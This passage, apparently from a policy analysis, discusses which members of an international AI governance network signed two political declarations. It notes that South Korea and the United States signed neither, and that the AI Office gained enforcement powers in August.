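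Seven of the nine signed at least one of the two texts. South Korea signed neither but already has a binding law, so its absence is weak evidence of its attitude to regulation. The United States also signed neither, which is consistent with its opposition to global controls. The texts are political statements by national leaders, and the staff who attend the network's meetings may have different concerns. No member government appears to have commented publicly on the AI Office's place in the network since the office gained its enforcement powers in August.
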